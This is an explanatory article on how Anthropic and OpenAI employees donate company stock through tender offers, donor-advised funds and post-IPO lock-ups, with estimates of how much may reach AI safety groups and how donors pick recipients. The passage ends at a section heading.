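An early pledge can leave an employee with more money committed to charity and less available for politics than they later want. Someone who promised half their equity to charity in 2022 might have decided by 2026 that legislation was more urgent, but could no longer redirect the pledged shares. Their other shares were also of little use for the 2026 midterm elections, because Anthropic went public two weeks after the vote. Until then, employees could give only from salary, savings and the proceeds of any stock they had sold, mainly in the February tender offer.

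Anthropic has separately given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic's new fund will be less help to advocates. Anthropic made it a company instead of a charity so that it could give in more ways, but ruled out using the fund's Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)).

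Some donors outside Anthropic have concluded that if large amounts of matched stock are going to 501(c)(3) charities, an engineer elsewhere with no match left to claim may do more by funding the political work that the match excludes.

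## How private company stock becomes a donation

An employee of a private company usually needs the company's permission to sell shares or give them away. In a tender offer, staff sell to a buyer the company has approved, and can then donate the cash. In a donation window, the company lets them transfer shares directly to a charity or a donor-advised fund (DAF). An IPO removes the need for permission once the lock-up period ends. OpenAI is still private, so its staff have had to rely on tender offers and donation windows.

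### Why donors give shares instead of cash

A donor who sells stock in a tender offer and gives the proceeds to a charity would owe tax on the sale, but a charity that sells donated shares generally owes none.

Suppose an early employee in California has $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing. They have held it for more than a year, and their other taxable income this year is over $1 million, so the top rates apply to the whole gain.

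| | Sell, then give the proceeds | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stock | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Federal capital gains tax (20%) | $200,000 | $0 |
| Federal net investment income tax (3.8%) | $38,000 | $0 |
| California income tax (13.3%) | $133,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Donor can deduct, before yearly limits | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |

The charity gets $371,000, or 59%, more from the shares than it would from the after-tax cash. AllMind, a service that summarises financial news, puts the benefit at up to 40%. That is close to the fraction of the sale lost to tax in this example, but it understates the charity's gain.

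Giving shares also saves the employee more tax. A federal deduction saves a top-rate taxpayer about 35 cents per dollar, so the gift of shares could save them $350,000 in federal tax, compared with $220,000 for the cash gift. They may not get the full saving, because donors can deduct gifts of stock only up to 30% of their income in any one year (60% for cash). They can use the remainder over the next five years, but someone with a steady income of $400,000 who gives away $5 million of stock will lose most of the deduction.

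The example fits people who joined early, when the company's stock was nearly worthless. Later hires often receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. These employees owe income tax on the full value of the shares when they receive them. If the price hasn't risen much since then, donating the shares saves little capital gains tax.

Shares in a private company have no market price, so a donor who wants to deduct more than $10,000 generally needs an independent appraisal. The appraiser may value the shares at less than investors paid in the latest funding round.

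For these reasons, OpenAI employees who could already sell stock still wanted a way to donate it. Anthropic employees have a stronger reason to donate stock, because the company matches donated shares.

### What happens in a tender offer

In a tender offer, the company and the buyer agree on a price, and the company decides who may sell and how much. In OpenAI's December 2024 offer, for example, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from staff at $210 a share, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024).

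Only people whose OpenAI restricted stock units dated back more than two years could sell shares to SoftBank. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company with more than 2,000 employees. They had until December 24 to decide, and each could sell up to $10 million. Together they were eligible to sell $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If they wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, current employees would go first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

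In earlier share sales, OpenAI had made it harder for former staff to take part than for current staff, and had penalised those who had joined competitors. In June 2024 it told employees that everyone would be able to participate equally, but it still gave current staff priority that December.

People who leave an AI company over its approach to risk are plausible donors to outside safety research, but if they can't sell or transfer their shares, they can give only from savings and later income. OpenAI employees had also feared losing vested equity for breaking non-disparagement terms, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity*. An employee with that worry can't safely promise the shares to a charity.

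A big advantage of tender offers for charities is that they give employees cash to donate, which a small research group can spend on salaries the same month. Selling stock and donating the proceeds may be the simplest way to give for employees who have modest holdings, or whose stock has barely gained value since they received it.

### The October 2025 sale at OpenAI

OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was about four times as large as SoftBank's. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by The Currency. OpenAI let each person sell up to $30 million. About 75 people sold the maximum, for a combined $2.25 billion or about a third of the total, and the rest averaged about $8 million each.

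Some sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds (DAFs), and the cap on sales may well have encouraged them. Someone who has just sold $30 million of stock, and isn't allowed to sell more, can give away the rest without changing how they live. Sellers may also have been unsure when they could next sell.

The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) supports this figure. That December, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Some reports give a 2025 valuation of $852 billion, but Ruwitch (2026) dates that figure to a funding round in March 2026.

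### OpenAI's donation window

OpenAI let staff donate stock in 2021 and 2022, then stopped. According to AllMind, the company said it needed tight control over its list of shareholders because of its unusual structure as a business with a nonprofit parent. It was also negotiating a broad restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the program stayed on hold until that was finished.

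This explanation is partly plausible, because in a tender offer the company knows who will own the stock afterwards, while donations could spread it among dozens of charities. But OpenAI could have limited gifts to a few large DAF providers, and it arranged share sales worth billions of dollars during the same pause. It may have put more work into letting staff sell shares, which helped it compete for researchers, than into letting them donate.

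Staff had expected a donation round after a share sale in early 2024. HR Grapevine instead links the expected round to SoftBank's purchase, but SoftBank made its offer only 11 months before the donation window opened, so a delay of about 18 months fits the earlier sale better.

In the donation round that The Verge reported on November 17, 2025, OpenAI staff had less time to respond than the 20 business days that a tender offer must allow. OpenAI strongly recommended that they talk to a tax or financial adviser first, and some found it hard to do so before the deadline. In the same period, they had to decide how much of their wealth to give away permanently, and those without a DAF had to set one up.

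Some employees also had less stock left to give because they had not known whether a donation round would ever come. Presumably they had sold shares in tender offers that they might otherwise have donated. The October buyers paid about $430 a share, and the fair market value had risen to about $483 by the donation window. At the tax rates in the example above, an employee who sold 1,000 shares in October had about $270,000 left to donate, while one who kept them for another month could donate stock worth about $483,000.

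The delay did not shrink the gifts of people who kept their stock throughout. The price more than doubled between SoftBank's offer and the donation window, and a charity that had received the shares earlier and kept them would have had the same gain. But a DAF that held OpenAI stock in 2024 might have been able to sell some in the later tender offers and start making grants in 2025. AI safety groups that needed money in those months could not use shares still in employees' accounts.

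A research group might wait two years for the money from OpenAI shares donated in November 2025, because the DAF provider probably needs another tender offer or a stock market listing to sell them.

### OpenAI's listing plans

In a September 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out taking the company public that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had to focus on what safety and alignment would require and on how the industry and governments could work together, and that it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

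OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Safety may have been the main reason for waiting in September, but weak demand has since given OpenAI a financial reason to wait as well.

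Donors still have to wait after a company goes public. If OpenAI went public at the end of June 2027 and locked up employees' shares for 180 days, most staff could not freely donate them until late December. Anyone who wants to donate OpenAI stock before then needs the company to open another donation window.

### Anthropic from tender offer to IPO

Anthropic based the price of its February 2026 tender offer on a funding round it was negotiating at the same time. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) put the valuation at $350 billion or more before the new investors' money. Transformer's mid-February figure of $380 billion includes that money, so the two figures imply about the same share price.

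Employees who sold in February got cash nine months before they could sell on the stock exchange, but by the IPO, the shares they had sold were worth more than three times as much. An employee who sold $100,000 of stock and gave the proceeds to an AI safety group may have helped it hire someone in the spring. If the same person had waited, they could have given the group over $300,000 in stock, though nobody could be sure of that in February.

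Anthropic also seems to have let staff donate stock while it was private. Its matching expense for the six months to March 2026 is hard to explain otherwise. Pollard reports that the company works with DAF providers such as Daffy, so employees do not have to find one willing to accept its shares.

Anthropic took more than five months to go public. It filed confidentially on June 1. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* explains that this let regulators comment on the company's documents before investors saw them. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and priced its shares at $83 on November 18.

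Ordinary employees sold no shares in the IPO itself. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to all of the shares sold by existing shareholders.

Other staff got their first chance to sell when trading opened on November 19. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares that day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the maximum at 315 million shares, including those of former employees, consultants and directors who are not founders. At the day's closing price, that many shares were worth about $31 billion, five times the limit of the February tender offer.

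It is not known how much of this allowance employees used. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and sales by eligible people could have made up at most 37% of that total. An employee with 20,000 shares could have sold 2,000 of them or, presumably, given them to a charity. The other 18,000 remained under lock-up.

### The share price since the IPO

Employees with most of their stock under lock-up have since seen its value change a great deal. The table shows what a gift of 10,000 shares would have been worth at different times.

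| Date (2026) | Price per share | Value of 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, IPO price | $83.00 | $830,000 |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $1,115,000 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $971,700 |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | $889,100 |
| November 23, close | $87.64 | $876,400 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $819,100 |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | $738,500 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1,064,500 |
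| December 3, high | $123.18 | $1,231,800 |

Canelakes gives the IPO price and the prices up to November 23, and Novaknown gives the close on November 24. At that close, the stock was below its IPO price, and anyone who had bought at the opening had lost 27%. On November 30 the stock rose 15.9% to its highest close so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

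EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported the December 3 high. *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported that the stock gained 8.3% that day and closed at a record.

The price rose by two-thirds in less than two weeks, from its low in late November to its high in December. Broader moves in technology stocks explain only some of the swings. On November 23, Anthropic fell even though the Nasdaq rose about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive.

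An employee who has pledged 10,000 shares owes that number whatever the price, so these swings leave the charity unsure how much money to expect. An employee who wants to give $1 million would have needed about 13,500 shares at the November low, but only about 8,100 at the December high.

### Anthropic's lock-up

A company and the banks that run its IPO use a lock-up to stop insiders from selling a large amount of stock before the share price has settled. For most of Anthropic's shareholders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from the IPO prospectus of November 18, so it ends by May 17, 2027. It could end sooner, after the company publishes its first-quarter 2027 results. The co-founders may have to wait up to 365 days, though they can sell some shares around day 180.

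Shares become available in stages. The dates and amounts below are from MarketWatch, and all the amounts are maximums.

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million, from staff and non-founder directors |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
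| After that | More batches, about two weeks apart after each set of results |

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders of stock options, restricted stock units and convertible notes could still receive. The four releases from December 15 to February 2 add up to about 8% of that total. It is unclear how many of these shares belong to employees rather than to investors and business partners. If the first release includes employees' shares, some employees could still donate before the end of the year. But many can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring, so their part of the early releases is probably small.

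Many lock-ups allow gifts of stock if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. An employee can then give shares to a DAF, which waits until the lock-up ends to sell them. Anthropic's staff apparently can't do this with most of their shares. An exception would not get cash to AI safety groups any sooner, but it would let employees transfer ownership before the lock-up ends. Without one, an employee who plans to donate in spring can still change their mind, unless they have made a binding pledge.

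The price may also fall as the lock-up ends. The fund manager Michael Kramer argues in MarketWatch that Anthropic's stock could drift lower over the next year as each release makes more shares available to trade. By early February, investors will be able to trade more than twice as many shares as Anthropic sold in the IPO. But not every holder will want to sell, and investors have known the schedule since the prospectus came out, so the current price should already reflect much of the expected selling. The stock's rise since late November isn't evidence either way, because the first release after the opening day is not until December 15.

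## How much money may reach AI safety

Forecasts of what Anthropic's employees will give to charity range from a few hundred million dollars to tens of billions, partly because the forecasters count different things. Employees can pledge stock years before it vests. Once they transfer it to a donor-advised fund (DAF), it can stay there for several more years, and the grant may then pay for malaria nets instead of AI safety research.

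The table separates these steps for Anthropic, the AI company with the most available data. OpenAI's staff also moved stock into DAFs in late 2025, but nobody seems to have published a total.

| Step | Best available figure |
|---|---|
| Stock that Anthropic employees have pledged, plus the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share |
| Stock that reached charitable accounts, October 2025 to March 2026 | Roughly $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion at the prices of the time |
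| Cash those accounts raised in the February 2026 tender offer | About $250 million |
| Grants from those accounts to AI safety | No public figure |

The second row is an inference from the cost of Anthropic's match, which exceeded $660 million over those six months. If Anthropic records the cost when employees hand over their shares, the stock they gave, excluding the match, was worth at least $220 million (if all of it was matched three-to-one) and at most about $660 million (if all of it was matched one-to-one).

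The third row comes from someone who advises AI safety donors and wrote about the tender offer in March 2026, partly from private information. Employees wanted their DAFs to sell more than $250 million of stock, but either Anthropic or the DAF provider capped the sales. The adviser guessed that about 99% of the stock promised to DAFs had not yet arrived. The match expense suggests that a slightly higher proportion had arrived. At February's share price, the pledges and match in the first row would have been worth around $20 billion, so $1 billion in DAFs would have been about 5% of the total.

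### What employees have pledged

TechCrunch estimates that employee pledges total $23 billion and matching stock $53 billion. Only the second figure comes fairly directly from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its S-1 that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30. At $95 each, those shares are worth roughly $53 billion.

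Estimating the employees' own pledges from there requires guessing how many shares Anthropic adds per pledged share. TechCrunch's figures imply that about 65% of the pledged stock gets the three-to-one match, but that split may be wrong. Employees would have pledged about $18 billion if all the pledged stock got three-to-one and $53 billion if it all got one-to-one, so the total including the match could be anywhere from $71 billion to $106 billion. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because early staff usually hold more valuable stock and can have twice as large a share of it matched.

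The $76 billion estimate might be too low. Roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are earmarked for the public good. The company's new fund accounts for 5% and the co-founders' pledges for about 8%, which leaves 7%, or about 1.2 billion shares, for employees and their match. TechCrunch's estimate works out to 800 million shares. The difference could be rounding or stock that employees had donated before September 30.

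The dollar figure also moves with the share price. The 800 million pledged shares were worth $59 billion at the November low and $99 billion at the December high. Some of the pledged stock presumably hasn't vested yet, and employees who quit before then will forfeit it. But the estimate also leaves out pledges made since September.

### The company's fund and the founders' pledges

News stories about Anthropic's IPO often gave a larger total of $156 billion. Canelakes explains that TechCrunch got this figure by adding together the employees' pledges, the match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund makes up $80 billion, so about half the total is company money that employees have no say over. The employees' own stock is about 15% of the total.

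Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into the fund. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the IPO price of $83. With that baseline, the first 50% rise would come at $124.50 a share. The stock came within $1.32 of that on December 3. Another 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion at that price, which is more than TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged in total from their own stock.

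AI safety groups may receive little of this. Anthropic says it does most of its work for the public benefit, including research relevant to AI safety, inside the company. It says the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to specific groups of people, with AI's effect on jobs as its main example. It has announced no timetable for spending. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares.

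The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders are the easiest to confuse with the employees' gifts. The seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares and have promised 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at about $79 billion using the last private share price. Less than a month later, they were worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

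The founders can revoke these pledges and have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. AI safety will have to compete with other causes for this money too. Dario Amodei outlined the pledge in a January essay about the risks of AI and argued that people who get rich from the technology have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. Pollard reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

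### Earlier forecasts of employee giving

People who follow AI safety funding tried to estimate the employees' donations long before the S-1. In early 2025, when investors were about to value Anthropic at $60 billion, one of them posted this calculation on a forum:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

The assumptions were that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, half of that stake had vested, and 20% of employees would donate 20% of their equity over four years. A one-to-one match would double the estimated funding to $180 million a year, and a three-to-one match would raise it to $360 million. A reader replied that the assumed donation rates were very optimistic.

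The earlier figures were too low, at least for pledges. About half of the staff take part, rather than the assumed 20%, and Anthropic's valuation at the IPO was 25 times as high as assumed. With those two changes, the formula gives $5.6 billion a year, or $22.5 billion over four years, which almost matches TechCrunch's $23 billion. The match is partly luck, since the 30% included the founders.

Another forum user guessed that Anthropic's employees would give between $250 million and $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years. If the inference from the match expense is right, the employees gave at least $200 million in six months.

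Forecasters in 2026 have tended to err the other way. The adviser's post from March put about 10% of Anthropic's equity in the hands of people who would spend it on longtermist causes, meaning work to improve the long-run future, of which AI safety is a large part. That would be $100 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. A similar calculation after the May funding round arrived at 7% for AI safety alone, by adding up three groups:

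| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of it that goes to AI safety | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The total is 7.5%, which the forecaster rounded down to 7%. The figure also covers only gifts the forecaster thought were well chosen, rather than every grant with "AI safety" in its description.

The staff row now looks too high. The forecaster assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their stock, or about 16% of the company. The S-1 figures suggest 4% to 5%, even with the match included. But the ratio between the forecaster's two guesses may still be useful. If 65% is pledged and 14% goes to AI safety, then AI safety gets about 22% of the pledged stock. Applying that ratio to $76 billion gives roughly $16 billion, spread over however many years it takes to spend. The forecaster called these quick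 guesses and told readers not to rely on them, but they are still about the only public attempt at this number.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast covers much more than donations from employees. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works at the payments company Stripe, predicted hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable funding from AI. The essay has shaped how charities talk about the coming money. The technology news site TNW (2026) sets out the arithmetic: donors with about $370 billion in assets who give away 10% a year would give $37 billion annually.

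Most of those assets don't belong to employees. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion of the total. Ransohoff assumed about $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, which leaves around $90 billion for its founders. On these numbers, employees would give $6 billion a year to all causes.

The total depends heavily on when the companies are valued. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the OpenAI foundation's 26% stake at only $130 billion, apparently based on OpenAI's 2025 valuation. If OpenAI raises money at the $1.25 trillion valuation it now wants, that stake would be worth about $325 billion. Ransohoff's method would then give about $50 billion a year, counting the stakes of Anthropic's founders and employees at the IPO price. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* quotes Ransohoff's range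 as $37 billion to $100 billion.

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a funding model, addresses this question more directly, estimating giving to AI safety, strictly defined, at $6.84 billion a year. That figure includes only giving by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and in the base case much of their stock doesn't become available to spend until 2028. The model uses a cautious estimate of $10.9 billion for the employees' pool. Replacing it with Ransohoff's $60 billion would bring the model's gross assets close to Ransohoff's total. Even with the same assets, estimates of grants can differ because they depend on guesses about how fast donors will sell their stock and what they will support.

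### An illustration of yearly giving

The table shows how much AI safety groups would receive in a year if all $76 billion reached DAFs. The amount depends on the share of the money that goes to AI safety and on the payout rate, which is the percentage of an account's assets that it grants in a year. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Share going to AI safety | 5% paid out | 10% paid out | 20% paid out | 25% paid out |
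|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 30% | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $5.7 billion |

On cautious assumptions, 10% of the money goes to AI safety and accounts pay out 5% a year, so AI safety gets $0.4 billion in a single year. If 30% goes to AI safety and accounts pay out 20%, it gets $4.6 billion, or 12 times as much. The payout rate has the largest effect on a single year's total, contributing a factor of four to that difference, while the share going to AI safety contributes a factor of three. The stock price matters less, having changed the value of the pledges by a factor of 1.7 between the November low and the December high.

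Over a longer period, the share going to AI safety matters more than the payout rate, because a slow payout mostly delays the money, while a grant to another cause takes it away from AI safety for good. An account that pays out 20% of its balance every year has granted two-thirds of the original money after five years, ignoring investment returns. At 5% a year it has granted less than a quarter, but the rest can still be granted later. Many AI safety donors would object that the delay is itself a loss, because they think the most dangerous period may come within a few years.

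Multiplying $76 billion by the 22% implied by the forecast above and by Ransohoff's 10% payout gives one possible middle estimate, about $1.7 billion a year. The funding model's $6.84 billion is about 2.3% of the assets it counts, which exclude those of employees, and 2.3% of $76 billion is also about $1.7 billion. I wouldn't put much weight on the agreement, because all these inputs are guesses.

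### How fast charitable accounts pay out

American DAFs hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of their assets each year, according to Fortune (2026). If the accounts of Anthropic's employees paid out at this rate, AI safety groups would get between $1.9 billion and $5.7 billion a year, as shown in the right-hand column of the table.

But that average may be a poor guide, because it combines donors who grant their money within months of putting it into a DAF with donors who leave it untouched for years. An engineer who suddenly has $20 million to give away, a demanding job and no staff could easily end up in the second group. Fortune warns that the incentives favour waiting, because donors get their tax deduction on the day they put the stock in. Adding $76 billion at once would also increase the assets in American DAFs by about a quarter.

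The 5% in the first column is roughly what US law makes private foundations distribute each year. DAFs have no such minimum, so they can distribute less. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in the two earlier waves of American wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to get them to give more. The same contributor thinks Ransohoff's total could be far too high or far too low.

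The 1% to 1.5% isn't directly comparable with a DAF payout rate, because rich people can spend the rest of their wealth on themselves or leave it to their children, while stock in a DAF can only go to charity. The low rate gives more reason for caution about the founders, who still own what they have pledged, than about employees whose shares are already in a DAF.

Anthropic's staff may also give faster than most donors. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have little reason to spread their grants over thirty years. Adam Nash, the chief executive of the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now", though Nash's company gains when they open accounts. In the March forecast, large-scale giving by staff starts three to nine months after the IPO, which would be between February and August 2027. Most of the stock is under lock-up until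 spring, so the second half of that window looks more realistic.

### Whether donors keep their pledges

Rich people's promises to give have a mixed record. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy advisers Geneva Global, is more sceptical that the AI money will be as transformative as people expect. It describes similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half their wealth, then about donor-advised funds, and then about the novelist MacKenzie Scott's donations.

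This record applies much better to Anthropic's founders than to its employees. Like billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, the founders have made a moral promise with no deadline. Many employees seem to have made binding pledges of particular shares, and for each pledged share they don't give, charity also loses up to three matching shares. These employees are more likely to leave the money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) than to keep it, while the founders could do either.

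The closest example from an earlier technology IPO is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Facebook, which went public in 2012. Coefficient has directed at least $8 billion since 2014, an average of about $650 million a year across all causes. By one estimate it will give $1.2 billion to AI safety alone in 2026, so a large part of the money has come more than a decade after the IPO. Coefficient had to hire grantmakers and find groups worth funding before it could spend at that rate. An employee with a few million dollars can move faster by giving to a few existing groups, but thousands of employees doing this at once would soon run out of such groups.

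Less is known about ordinary staff who got rich from earlier IPOs. Many of them gave through donor-advised funds, whose providers don't have to reveal which donor recommended a grant, so there is no good record of how much they pledged or how long they took to give it.

### Compared with what the field receives now

People who track AI safety funding put the total at around $1 billion in 2025 and about $1.6 billion in 2026. Coefficient provides $1.2 billion of the 2026 total, and all other funders provide about $400 million. The cautious case of $400 million a year would add a quarter to the field's funding and roughly match what funders other than Coefficient now give. The generous case of $4.6 billion would be nearly three times the current total.

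Employees' DAFs can't have made that kind of difference in 2026. If they had granted all $250 million from the tender offer to AI safety, it would have been about a sixth of the year's funding. If they had granted the forecast's 22%, it would have been $55 million. Employees could also have given from the billions they received for stock they sold themselves, but Anthropic matches donated shares, so they had a good reason to donate shares instead and keep the cash for other purposes.

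Some of the new money may replace grants that other funders would have made. If an Anthropic employee pays for a research group that Coefficient was about to fund, Coefficient can spend its money on something else, and the field gains only if that is also AI safety work. So far Coefficient doesn't seem to be reducing its grants. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in July that it might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected surge in donations.

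The field would also have to find uses for the money. Funding has been growing by about 60% a year, and at that rate it would pass $6 billion in 2029, which is about this year's funding plus the generous case. Three more years of such growth may depend on Anthropic money arriving. One forecaster expects AI safety nonprofits to need only about $7 billion in today's money between now and the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. On that view, donors with more to spend would need to fund something other than nonprofits, such as computing power for AI systems to do safety research.

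## How employee donors choose recipients

An AI researcher with $5 million in a donor-advised fund still has to choose recipients, usually on top of a demanding job. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post by someone at Senterra Funders who has worked with major donors, reports that most Anthropic employees the writer had spoken to did not want to evaluate charities. They preferred to find a fund manager they trusted and let that person choose. These employees may want more help than colleagues who don't talk to people who work with donors, but the preference makes sense for anyone with a lot of money and little free time.

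An employee can give directly to an organisation, pay into a fund shared with other donors, work with an adviser or large grantmaker, or use a website where people request money for projects. These options differ mainly in how much say the employee keeps over who receives the money.

### Direct gifts

Employees who give directly choose the recipient themselves. Direct giving has no minimum or fee, and choosing takes little time if the donor already knows the organisation, for instance because a former colleague runs it.

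Unfamiliar organisations have a harder time attracting donations. Staff at leading AI companies get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, according to *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, by an adviser at Ultra Philanthropy. When someone in a WhatsApp group asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees, members suggested their own projects, many of which plainly didn't fit the request.

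The adviser wants charities to stop emailing these donors and instead earn high ratings from evaluators the donors already trust, such as GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. The adviser admits that this is convenient advice for an intermediary to give. One reader replied that cold approaches had worked for them, and that the advice leaves newcomers dependent on a few gatekeepers. But a donor who ignores unsolicited emails and has no other help will mostly fund groups they have already heard of. EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, argues that the groups that are easiest to find are often the ones that least need more money.

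Some groups turn these donors away to protect their independence. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI company executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not currently accept personal donations from employees of leading AI companies.

### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, the fund's managers read applications and choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was for years an obvious choice for AI safety donors, and from 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Its grantmaking had slowed well before the Anthropic IPO. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the fund's grants at $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025.

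EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead wrote that other grantmakers now cover much of the work that few people funded in 2017, and that they are very interested in how to spend billions from AI company employees.

The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations of any size and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. It has one full-time grantmaker and had published no grants by November 1. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation can't use its evaluation of the old fund to vouch for the new one, because the team and scope have changed. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had about 2,000 donors. Employees who want to give a few thousand dollars from their salaries now have fewer established AI safety funds to choose from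 than a year ago.

Donors with more than $100,000 can join Longview's private funds. Longview reports on these funds only to their donors, which lets it support confidential or riskier projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. One of the funds, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, has part-time evaluators who assess applications and advise several funders at once. It charges 5% on top of grants, so a donor who gives $100,000 pays another $5,000, of which $3,000 goes to Lightcone Commons and $2,000 to the evaluators. Funders who give large amounts pay a lower rate.

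### Advisers and large grantmakers

Longview advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. It works out a giving strategy with them, recommends grants and checks the recipients. The donor has the final say, but a busy donor has little basis for rejecting a recommendation, so the adviser may largely decide where the money goes.

Coefficient Giving seeks donors who give more than $250,000 a year. They can join one of its funds and let its staff choose the grants. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, co-founder Cari Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. Much of the outside money it raises probably goes to causes other than AI safety. Coefficient told Transformer in early 2026 that it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors for global health and wellbeing over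 the previous few years.

The table uses Manifund's figures, many of which are estimates. The figures cover money from all donors, and none of these organisations publishes how much of it comes from technology employees.

| Organisation | Smallest donor it seeks | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $250,000 a year | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $1 million a year for advice; over $100,000 for private funds | $60 million | $200 million |
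| Lightcone Commons | Some chance of giving $50,000 in the next round | None | $45 million |
| Manifund | None stated | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | None | $1.2 million, as the Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |

Some money appears twice because these organisations also fund one another's projects. Longview's $200 million figure was a target stated in hiring materials that it has since taken down.

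Employees can also go to smaller advisers, such as Ultra Philanthropy or Bedrock Philanthropy. An adviser at Ultra argues that two organisations like Coefficient would be better than one twice the size, because donors would get more than one view of what matters. But new advisers may know the same people as existing ones and recommend the same grants, so the number of firms is only a rough guide to the variety of advice.

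### Manifund and its regrantors

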